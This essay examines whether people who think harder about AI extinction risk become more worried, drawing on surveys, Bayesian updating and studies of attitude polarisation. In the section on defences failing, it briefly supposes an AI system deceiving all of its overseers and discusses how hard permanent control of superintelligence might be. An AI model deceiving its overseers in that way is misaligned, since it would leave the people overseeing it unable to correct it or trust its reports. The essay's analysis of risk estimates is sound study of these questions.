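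Kapoor and colleagues wrote with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026 that they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They describe the opposing view, that superintelligence will overcome every such obstacle, as technological determinism, and attribute it to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also note that AI systems do much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

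A definition of careful thought that excluded these three would be hard to justify. They would also be easy to overlook in a collection of risk estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued in an essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, and they disagree with the pessimists largely about how society would respond to advanced AI. They regard aligning AI systems as one defence among many and resilience as the most neglected, so they might well answer yes if a survey question covered only whether they were concerned about AI risk.

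Others accepted the case for AI risk and later gave it up. A mathematician and computer scientist who had thought AI safety would be a good career dropped the idea after deciding that belief in AI risk rested mostly on biased thinking. One bias came from wording. The phrase "self-driving car" suggests a driver with intentions, while "pre-driven car" suggests a product that does what its engineers built it to do and fails clumsily when something unexpected happens. The mathematician found no argument for AI risk convincing after rewriting it in the plainer language. Another bias was the appeal of cosmic significance to someone who already had respect and enjoyable work. The last was a reluctance to assign very small probabilities. People readily write the number of atoms in the universe with dozens of zeros, but feel absurd giving a risk a probability with dozens of zeros after the decimal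 point.

This honest testimony shows that further thought sometimes reduces concern. It is weaker as an argument against the risk, since someone can believe a true thing because it flatters them. The "pre-driven" description fits software whose makers wrote out its rules better than it fits systems that learn from data, and the unpredictability of those systems is a large part of the worry. Accounts from unpersuaded people, like the lists of converts, can't show how common such people are.

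### The comparison with philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 18.93% of 1,770 philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism, and 66.95% accepted or leaned towards atheism. Among those who specialise in the philosophy of religion, 69.5% favoured theism, according to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) cites an earlier survey in which 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. That survey included only 47 philosophers of religion, but two later surveys, which included 119 and 271, also found very large gaps.

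One could conclude that the people who know the arguments best find them convincing. De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had entered the field and whether their beliefs had changed, and analysed 139 replies. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for specialising, a third mentioned philosophical interest, and about 7% mentioned a wish to spread or defend their views.

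Their changes of belief nearly cancelled out, with 17 going from belief to non-belief and 13 the other way. Among the 118 who were theists, atheists or agnostics when they replied, 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. By these answers, the number of believers in this group had changed by about one. Such changes can't explain why most of them are theists, so most of the gap probably comes from who enters the field. However, the replies leave out anyone who lost their faith and then left the philosophy of religion.

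The wider profession isn't a neutral standard either. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that religious students may find philosophy unwelcoming and leave, while students who already lean towards atheism stay. Similarly, if AI researchers as a whole are less worried about AI risk than safety specialists, selection may have affected both groups.

The comparison shows that selection can produce a gap of more than 50 percentage points between specialists and their colleagues, but not that it produced the gap on AI risk. The two cases differ. Many people acquire a religion in childhood, long before they could study its philosophy, whereas few grow up with a settled opinion about superintelligence. Prior belief therefore has less influence on who studies AI risk, although a gloomy temperament or a love of science fiction might draw some people to the subject. Religious belief can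 also make the philosophy of religion more rewarding, since many of De Cruz's respondents wanted to understand their own faith better, whereas an AI researcher who accepts the case for AI risk may have to doubt the value of their own work. Finally, the main arguments about God are centuries old, while the evidence about AI changes every few months and can alarm people long after they chose their field, as it did Hinton and Bengio.

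## The view that prior beliefs decide the outcome

A third view is that prior beliefs explain most of the difference between the conclusions of two people who study AI risk equally hard. People start with different estimates and trust abstract argument to different degrees, so hours of thought leave most of them near where they began. Selection can explain who ends up studying AI risk, but not why people who put in the same effort finish so far apart.

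In 2021, a data scientist in Finland decided to read about AI risk until she understood why others were worried. She had a master's degree in computer science and several years of experience in machine learning. The subject kept coming up in a local group she helped run for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about AIs built by aliens in other universes. Russell's *Human Compatible* persuaded her that people could approach the problem sensibly, though the problem still seemed remote from any method she knew. After then taking a course on AI safety, she could explain why some easy solutions fail, but she still had no settled view of how much the risk mattered.

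When she asked worried friends what they had read before they were convinced, the most common answer was that they had always found the subject important and had started reading for that reason. Through the course, she also found three people who had a background in machine learning before they came to AI safety. All three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. Technically trained readers can react to the same book in opposite ways.

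### Trust in theory and trust in track records

Some people will follow a series of plausible steps to a startling conclusion, while others understand the steps but give them little weight until they see direct evidence. These skeptics prefer base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Many technologies have alarmed people and none has wiped out humanity, so the skeptics start with a very low probability of extinction, and an argument about hypothetical machines barely changes it. Their opponents answer that superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies in the ways that matter. They can add that nobody would be alive to record an extinction, so its absence from history is weaker evidence than it looks.

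Someone with little trust in theory may never seriously consider extinction. A researcher might write 5% on a survey without having held that estimate before or thinking about it again. In that case, the researcher has no stable estimate for an argument to change.

Caution about predictions also differs from caution about decisions. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2001 with a toll bridge. A cautious planner would assume half as many drivers as expected when forecasting revenue, but ten times as many, most of them in overloaded trucks, when designing the bridge. Similarly, a person who wants strong evidence before predicting disaster from AI could still want AI companies to design for much worse conditions than they expect.

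In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) describes a similar conflict within himself. He laughed when he first heard of AI risk in 2013. Reading and conversation convinced him that the argument was serious, but at gut level he still expected life to go on as normal. He used to treat this lack of alarm as an important sign that the argument might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because gut feelings are a poor guide to unfamiliar futures. For example, young men who volunteer for a war may sincerely say that they expect to see friends die and still be shocked by the trenches.

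### Which outcome needs many things to go right

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the exact points on which optimists and pessimists differ. They used three language models to analyse what guests had said about AI in the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. The models sorted each guest's premises into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values, then compared opposing arguments, including those of guests who had never met. In a September 2026 revision, they count 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk.

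Facts made up about 39% of the premises in the podcast arguments but only 19% of the root disagreements, meaning those that don't depend on another disagreement. Causal beliefs and forecasts together also made up about 39% of the premises, but they accounted for two thirds of the root disagreements. Values accounted for 11%. If this is right, learning more about today's AI systems won't settle much. The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal beliefs more than to morals. The podcast evidence is limited because one host chose the guests and most of the arguments included at least one premise that the models had to fill in.

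LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates are about as far apart as possible, both appeared on the show. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up. For example, he expects that a personal AI assistant at least as smart as the attacker would block manipulative messages as a spam filter does, and that new discoveries would spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. On this view, many defences have to fail before there is a catastrophe. If there were five, each with an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of all five failing would be about 0.03%.

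Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, with no second chance. On this view, safety requires everything to go right. If people had a 99% chance of keeping control in any given year, their chance of keeping it for a hundred years would be only 37%.

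The arithmetic in both calculations is correct, and the invented inputs matter less than the structure. The first calculation assumes that defences fail independently, but an AI system that can deceive one overseer might deceive them all. The second assumes that a single failure is final, but people might notice and repair small failures before a fatal one. So Sempere's objection to multiplying many uncertain steps can apply to either side's argument, depending on which outcome one divides into steps.

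### Updating in odds

Odds make it easier to see how far an argument should move someone. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, then takes one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

If a medical test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten, which is fairly strong evidence. The table shows how evidence of that strength, and evidence 25 times stronger, would change four people's beliefs.

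| Starting estimate | After evidence ten times likelier if catastrophe is coming | After evidence 250 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 20% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 72% |
| 10% | 53% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.6% |

The person who starts at 0.1% moves by less than one percentage point and the person who starts at 10% moves by 43, although both have responded correctly to the same evidence. An observer might wrongly call the first person closed-minded. Moving from 0.1% to 20% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 250. Two independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by ten would bring this person to 9%, and three would bring them to 50%. But further reading may not add much evidence, because ten books that repeat one argument provide little more than one book does.

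People also disagree about how much evidence an argument provides. One reader might think that a case this persuasive would exist 90% of the time if the danger were real and 9% of the time if it weren't, which gives the factor of ten. Another reader who also can't find a flaw might think that clever people could produce an equally persuasive case for 60% of false alarms. The factor is then only 1.5, and an estimate of 0.1% rises to 0.15%.

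### Arguments one cannot fault

If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, the factor is 1 and the estimate shouldn't move. Alexander defends this response in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first published in 2013. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Each seemed to prove his theory, but the theories contradicted one another, so some of the proofs had to be false. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should trust the professors. He would now agree that a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age makes sense, but he wouldn't change his mind because of it.

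Alexander thinks most people are right to do this most of the time, because otherwise any skilled talker could lead them into a bad investment or a cult. But he admits that people who never learn this defence, though more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, are the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

The essay isn't about AI risk, which Alexander takes seriously. His defence depends on an expert consensus, which AI risk lacks, so it is hard to apply there. A person who refuses to follow the arguments will probably keep whatever view they or their friends already had, which is reasonable only if that view was reasonable to begin with. An experienced machine learning engineer also has less excuse for refusing than Alexander had with arguments about the Bronze Age, at least for the parts that concern how people train AI systems.

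### What a person can expect to believe later

Bayes' rule also limits how a person can expect their view to change. In an example from *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), an analyst is unsure how often some process succeeds and plans to observe it twice. The analyst currently estimates the success rate at 1/2. Two successes would raise the estimate to 2/3, one would leave it at 1/2, and none would lower it to 1/3. The analyst assigns these results probabilities of 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10, so the average later estimate is 1/2, the same as the current one.

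Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the general rule in a few lines. For a claim H and a possible observation E:

P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

The left side is today's estimate, and the right side is the average of the estimates the person would hold after looking, weighted by how likely each result is. If someone expects that average to be higher than today's estimate, they already have a reason to raise today's estimate.

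If a person's risk estimate is 0.1%, the average of the estimates they expect to hold later should also be 0.1%. No later estimate can be below zero, so a 10% chance of ending at 1% is enough to produce that average. This person therefore can't coherently give themselves more than a 10% chance of ending above 1%, or more than a 0.5% chance of ending at 20%. Carlsmith asks people who dismiss AI risk whether they are really that confident they will never become worried.

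People can still expect their estimates to move in one direction most of the time. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% if superhuman AI arrives by 2040 and at zero otherwise, and thinks arrival by then is 80% likely. Their estimate today is 4%. It has an 80% chance of rising to 5% and a 20% chance of falling to zero, which average out to 4%. Carlsmith gives this kind of case as an example of how a fairly unworried person can reasonably expect to grow more worried, but only within limits.

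Under this rule, a calm person who believes Herd's claim should already be far more worried if they think that studying the arguments would probably raise their estimate from 0.1% to 20%, and that the change would reflect good evidence. Otherwise, they have to believe that the study would mislead them. Similarly, someone can expect a month with a cult to change their beliefs without adjusting them in advance, because the change wouldn't reflect good evidence.

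Each side can also sincerely expect careful thought to support its view. *Information Validates the Prior* proves that, under certain conditions, Anne expects better evidence to bring Bob's estimate closer to her own starting point. Suppose Anne's estimate is 50% and Bob's is 0.1%, and both will see the result of a test as accurate as the medical one above. Anne expects Bob's estimate to rise to about 0.5% on average, and Bob expects Anne's to fall to about 17%. These expectations follow from their own beliefs about what the test will find, not from arrogance. Herd's confidence that thought produces pessimism is therefore what one would expect from a sincere pessimist, whether or not he is right.

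### Experiments on thought and mixed evidence

Real people don't calculate like this, and some experiments suggest that thinking strengthens whatever view they start with. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, gave 64 psychology students descriptions of fictitious people, each consisting of four or eight adjectives. The students rated how much they liked each person, spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or filling in an unrelated questionnaire, and then rated the person again. After thinking, 52% of the ratings had become more extreme in their original direction, compared with 39% after the questionnaire. In an earlier experiment, Tesser and a colleague had found that such shifts became steadily more likely the longer people thought.

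Tesser and Cowan suggest that thinking about someone generates new beliefs that fit the first impression. If you picture someone as warm and honest, you may also imagine them as generous. The effect was clear when four adjectives described the person and absent when eight did, perhaps because more information leaves less to imagine.

This could describe a person who hears one sentence about killer robots and broods on it or scoffs at it, but it fits a person working through a book of detailed arguments less well. *Message-induced polarization and depolarization* (2005) notes that the research literature predicts that mere thought makes attitudes more extreme and analyzing reasons makes them less so. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, found that the effect of mere thought depends partly on how confident people are in their thoughts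 and can reverse when they have too much time to think.

The more famous experiment is in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which studied 48 Stanford students with strong views on the death penalty, half for and half against. They all read two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each. Each side thought the study that supported its view was better conducted. Afterwards, on a scale from −8 to 8, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against. Many people have taken this to mean that balanced evidence increases disagreement.

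The first half of the result has held up well. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, also found that people rate arguments about gun control and affirmative action as stronger when they agree with them. The second half has a serious flaw, because it relies on the students' own estimates of how much they had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarisation in reported change on the death penalty. But according to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, researchers who compared people's attitudes before and after found no polarisation, and any movement was towards the middle. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation happens after mixed evidence, but infrequently. They separated it from cases in which someone neutral arrives at a moderate opinion.

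The original study also had no comparison group, but *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) did. The 118 participants who read the same mixed evidence as the Stanford students also reported moving apart. But Guess and Coppock randomly assigned other people to different combinations of studies for and against the death penalty. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* estimates that switching from two opposing studies to two supporting ones would make supporters 0.68 scale points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 0.23 points more so. The estimates for opponents were too uncertain to rule out no effect, but neither group showed signs of backlash.

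Coppock (2016) found much the same in twenty survey experiments on subjects such as immigration and global warming. People with very different starting views moved slightly in the direction of the evidence, and most of the effects lasted at least ten days. This fits the third view better than it fits polarisation. If everybody moves a little in the same direction, they all learn something, but the gap between them stays about as wide. None of these experiments involved weeks of study, though, and people may have firmer opinions about the death penalty than about superintelligence.

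### Large changes of mind

Some people, including Hinton and Bengio, have changed their minds a great deal, which is an obvious objection to the third view. A defender of that view can answer that they already accepted much of the argument and then learned a surprising fact about AI's progress. Suppose a researcher thinks human-level AI would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if it arrived within twenty years, but sees only a 2% chance of it arriving that soon. The risk from such an early arrival is 0.6%. If a new system convinces the researcher that the chance of early arrival is 60%, the estimate rises thirtyfold to 18%, even though the researcher's trust in the argument hasn't changed.

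Other large changes may happen because the initial estimate meant little. Someone who says 0.1% because it sounds suitably small hasn't weighed the evidence, so when they first think about the question, they may be forming an opinion for the first time. Carlsmith recommends that people just say "oops" and change their estimate rather than defend an old one for consistency.

These answers are plausible, but they make the view too easy to defend. A defender can credit prior beliefs when a reader stays calm, and can still do so when a reader becomes alarmed by saying that their real prior beliefs were different. To avoid this, researchers would have to record people's risk estimates, their forecasts for AI and their trust in theoretical argument before they read anything, and use those answers to predict whose estimates will change. The view would be hard to defend if many people with firm estimates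 near 0.1% and little trust in theory read the arguments on both sides, heard no news about AI in the meantime, and ended above 10%.

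## Are AI researchers who have thought more about it more worried?

The mildest version of Herd's claim is that people who have thought more about AI risk are more worried about it, for whatever reason. The best evidence comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* two years later. One table in its appendix, which seems to support Herd strongly, is almost certainly wrong.

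### How AI Impacts ran the survey

The researchers collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Respondents could earn $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

With a response rate this low, people who fear AI may have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues therefore described the topic in the invitation as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The researchers also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who hadn't, and women were 66% as common. The industry gap probably matters little, because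 the median extinction estimate was 5% in both industry and academia.

These checks don't measure the views of the 85% who didn't reply. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If 48% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, then most AI researchers would put the chance below 5%. A ten-point difference is quite possible even between groups with similar citations and job titles. The finding that a large minority of AI researchers see a substantial risk is much safer, because it would hold even if the difference were far bigger.

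### What the researchers said about extinction

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents also assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst of the five was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The results come from the paper and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

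| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if the machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%.

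Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so answers to the second question should have been lower than answers to the first, but they were higher. The last question produced a much lower mean than the first, even though it covers similar outcomes and tells people to assume that the machines exist. Perhaps people gave catastrophe a lower probability because their five numbers had to add up to 100%. Changing the question moved the mean by about seven points, so a gap of a few points between two groups of researchers needn't mean much.

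These answers are three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 10% of those invited replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. On the first question, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

The doubling overstates how much answers changed. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, 47% of people gave at least 10% on one question and 51% did on another, yet the medians were 5% and 10%. Across all three extinction questions, the share giving at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Some of that small rise may come from differences in who replied, since AI Impacts did not follow the same people from one round to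 the next.

Researchers may have become more worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. But these are different questions, and neither required a risk estimate.

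### The table on thought

AI Impacts also asked how much people had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Its *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, lists the five possible answers. They include "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a great deal", with the example "This has been a particular interest of mine".

The paper's appendix breaks down answers by how much respondents had thought about the subject, but its figures don't fit the survey's overall result. It reports that 34% of the 621 people who had thought "very little" or "a little" gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 71% of the 1,113 who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal".

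| Amount of thought | People | Share above 10% | Number above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little or a little | 621 | 34% | 211 |
| A lot or a great deal | 1,113 | 71% | 790 |
| Everyone who answered | 2,704 | at most 38% | at most 1,028 |
| Everyone else, by subtraction | 970 | at most 3% | at most 27 |

The remaining people should be mostly those who had thought "a moderate amount". It is hard to believe that only 3% of them gave more than 10%, when 34% of those who had thought less and 71% of those who had thought more did. Rounding can raise the 3% to 5% at most, and the true figure should be lower still because the overall 38% includes people who gave exactly 10%. If the two group sizes were attached to the wrong columns, the middle group's figure would be about 21%, which is still below both of the others.

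Another table in the same appendix lists the median chance of an extremely bad outcome as 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less. If 71% of a group give a chance above 10%, the group's median has to be above 10%.

The figures for extremely good outcomes are also inconsistent. In the first table, 41% of those who had thought more and 68% of those who had thought less gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance. The medians in the second table are 15% and 10% respectively, which is impossible with those shares. Swapping the 41% and the 68% would make them consistent with the medians, so someone may have mixed up the columns. No swap would make the 71% consistent, because both groups have a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes.

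The 34% and 71% figures appear in both the preprint and the journal version, but they are unreliable. The medians are more credible because they agree with the overall results. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can recompute both tables.

### How large the link probably is

On the three extinction questions combined, people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, and people who had thought little gave 5%. This is the survey's best evidence for a link between more thought and more worry, and it gives some support to Herd's view. AI Impacts describes the estimates of those who had thought more as "similar and somewhat higher", which is a fair summary of these medians but fits poorly with a 71% to 34% difference.

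The gap could be smaller than it looks, for the same reason as the rise between 2023 and 2024. The medians could be several points apart even if the share giving at least 10% was slightly under half in one group and slightly over half in the other. Both groups' medians for extremely bad outcomes are 5%, but their higher estimates could still differ modestly.

AI Impacts invited people to take its survey because they had published AI research, regardless of their views on its dangers. This makes the survey especially useful for testing the claim, because it could include someone who studied the arguments in 2017, dismissed them and returned to other AI research. Such people are missing from lists of converts and from the staff of safety organisations, though they could still have declined to answer the survey.

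A median of 9% means that about half of the researchers who had thought a lot about the subject put the risk below 10%. Herd said that almost everyone who works on the problem puts it far above 10%. Both can be true, because a researcher who has "thought enough to have my own views" may have spent only a weekend on the subject, compared with ten years for some safety specialists. But many AI researchers have evidently thought a good deal about the risk and still give estimates that Herd would consider low.

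That example also shows a weakness of the scale. It defines "a lot" of thought by whether someone has formed views, and "a great deal" by whether the subject is a particular interest, rather than by hours spent. Someone who has read for fifty hours and is still undecided might choose a lower answer than someone who made up their mind quickly. The scale also doesn't record whether people had read arguments for the danger, against it or both.

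Researchers with more experience in AI were slightly less worried. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 51.4% of those with ten or more years in their field and 48% of those with twenty or more. Citation counts made little difference. Thinking about AI risk may raise people's estimates, but working on AI for a long time doesn't seem to, although older researchers may differ from younger ones in other ways.

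### Criticism of the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* opens with the headlines that followed the preprint, all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which the headlines left out. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, but thinks the share may be low, partly because some respondents wrote in about other disasters.

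AI Impacts has a good answer to the objection that the result came from worried people replying more often. Researchers who had barely thought about the subject are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI, and their median was also 5%. That answer doesn't cover people who refuse because they dislike this kind of research. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such surveys, but twelve replies are too few to estimate how common that reason is.

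Others question the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because both also fund AI safety work. AI Impacts replies that funding for the survey was easy to find, so it had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. I find this fairly convincing, since a group that wanted a frightening result could have run the survey without paying thousands of respondents.

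A harder objection is that people who rarely deal with small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something like one in a million. In a separate study, members of the public gave estimates of extinction nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. AI Impacts answers that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. It adds that if reflection lowered estimates, people who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower ones, and they don't. Whatever causes the link between thought and worry, this second point makes it less likely that the typical 5% is a careless reply that people would abandon after some thought. But a researcher can think about AI for years without comparing its risk with the probabilities of rare events.

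### Two older surveys

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two top machine learning conferences, and 68% thought AI safety research should have higher priority.

Support for safety research is a poor measure of worry, though, because people can want more of it without expecting a disaster. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent to Zhang's survey gave a 2% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, far more than the share who put the risk at 10% or higher. Field has more direct evidence for Herd's claim, having found that familiarity with safety concepts was correlated with concern.

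Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom compared several groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One was 72 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Another was 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors. On average, the conference group gave a 24% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, meaning an existential catastrophe, and the most cited authors gave 8%.

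That gap is much larger than the one between 9% and 5%, as one would expect from a selection effect. In 2012 most AI researchers considered AGI a fringe subject, and few people would travel to a conference on it unless they already took it seriously. The samples are also small, and the most cited authors who replied may not have been typical.

The conference group also gave a higher chance to an extremely good outcome, 28% against 20%. The 2023 medians show a similar pattern, with 15% among researchers who had thought more and 10% among those who had thought less. Perhaps thinking a lot about advanced AI mainly leads people to believe that it will change the world enormously, or perhaps people who already believe that are the ones who think about it. Either way, asking only about catastrophe would make them look more pessimistic than they are.

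### Why thought and worry might go together

If the gap between 9% and 5% is real, thinking about the arguments may have raised some researchers' estimates, as Herd believes. Other researchers may have become worried first, perhaps after seeing a new system do something unexpected, and then started reading. Grace and colleagues say it isn't clear how to interpret the comparison, because "people who think a lot may do so because they are concerned". Memory could add to the gap, since a worried person may recall more hours of thought than a calm person who read the same books.

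A third trait could also lead researchers both to think more about AI's effects and to worry more about them, most obviously an expectation that human-level AI will arrive soon. A researcher who expects it in ten years has more reason to do both than one who expects it in eighty. Background might matter too. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than others did, and their median extinction estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. If they had also thought more about the subject, thought and worry could be linked even if thinking changed no one's level of worry.

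One could try to remove such influences by comparing only researchers who expect human-level AI at about the same date. If those who had thought more were still more worried, their expectations about timing couldn't fully explain the difference. But this comparison might hide some of the effect of thinking about AI, because some researchers may have become worried after their reading convinced them that AI will arrive soon. They would look no different from researchers who had always expected it soon. Telling the two groups apart would require knowing what each researcher expected before they started reading, and AI Impacts asked everyone only afterwards.

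## How estimates differ between safety specialists, forecasters and the public

AI Impacts compared AI researchers with one another. Safety specialists, superforecasters and the public differ much more in what they know, so comparing them should be a better test of whether people who have studied AI risk more are also more worried about it. But these groups have mostly answered different questions, and wording alone can produce a large gap between estimates.

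Two projects reduce this problem by asking several groups the same questions. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts and a group of US adults recruited from randomly sampled home addresses. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, some of which covered business, policy or ethics (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). They are therefore a more varied group than the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

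The other project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer a new set of questions every month or two. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

The table lists results from both projects alongside surveys of safety specialists and recent polls. Some results are the median probability that people gave, and others are the share of people who chose an answer. For example, the panel and Pew both reported 35% for the public, but the panel's figure is a probability and Pew's is a share of people.

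| Group and date | Who took part | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety specialists, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 people contacted, mostly through AI and safety organisations | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | Median 30% |
| Existential risk specialists, February 2026 | 59 people invited to a summit | "Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", from any cause | Median 25% |
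| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers, 10% of those invited | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | Median 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 people in a forecasting tournament | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | Standing panel | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
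| Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | Same panel | Same question | Median 70% |
| Public, May–June 2026 | Same panel | Same question | Median 35% |
| AI experts, August–October 2024 | 1,013 US conference authors and presenters | AI will cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% likely, 46% unlikely |
| US public, August 2024 | 5,410 adults from randomly sampled addresses | Same question | 35% likely, 18% unlikely |
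| British public, July–August 2024 | 1,452 adults online | Name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years | 9% named AI |
| US voters, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| US public, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults online | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
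| US public, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

### The same group can come first or last

Superforecasters gave extinction a very low probability in 2022, well below the 3% that AI experts gave in the same tournament. Yet they gave the highest estimate of any group when the panel asked about an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Cyberattacks and software failures already happen, so a forecaster who relies on precedent can expect a bad one without believing in superintelligence, and can still consider extinction very unlikely because it has no precedent.

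Whether the public or AI experts expect more harm from AI also varies between surveys. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, the public was more likely than experts to expect AI to cause major harm to humans. In the forecasting panel, the experts' median estimate was almost twice the public's. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, and they sampled different experts, but their questions also differed. Pew didn't define "major harm to humans", so an engineer could be fairly sure that an AI error will kill 50 people by 2050 and still not count that as major harm.

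In Pew's survey, experts were 15 points less likely than the public to expect major harm and 28 points more likely to call it unlikely. Much of the public had no firm view either way.

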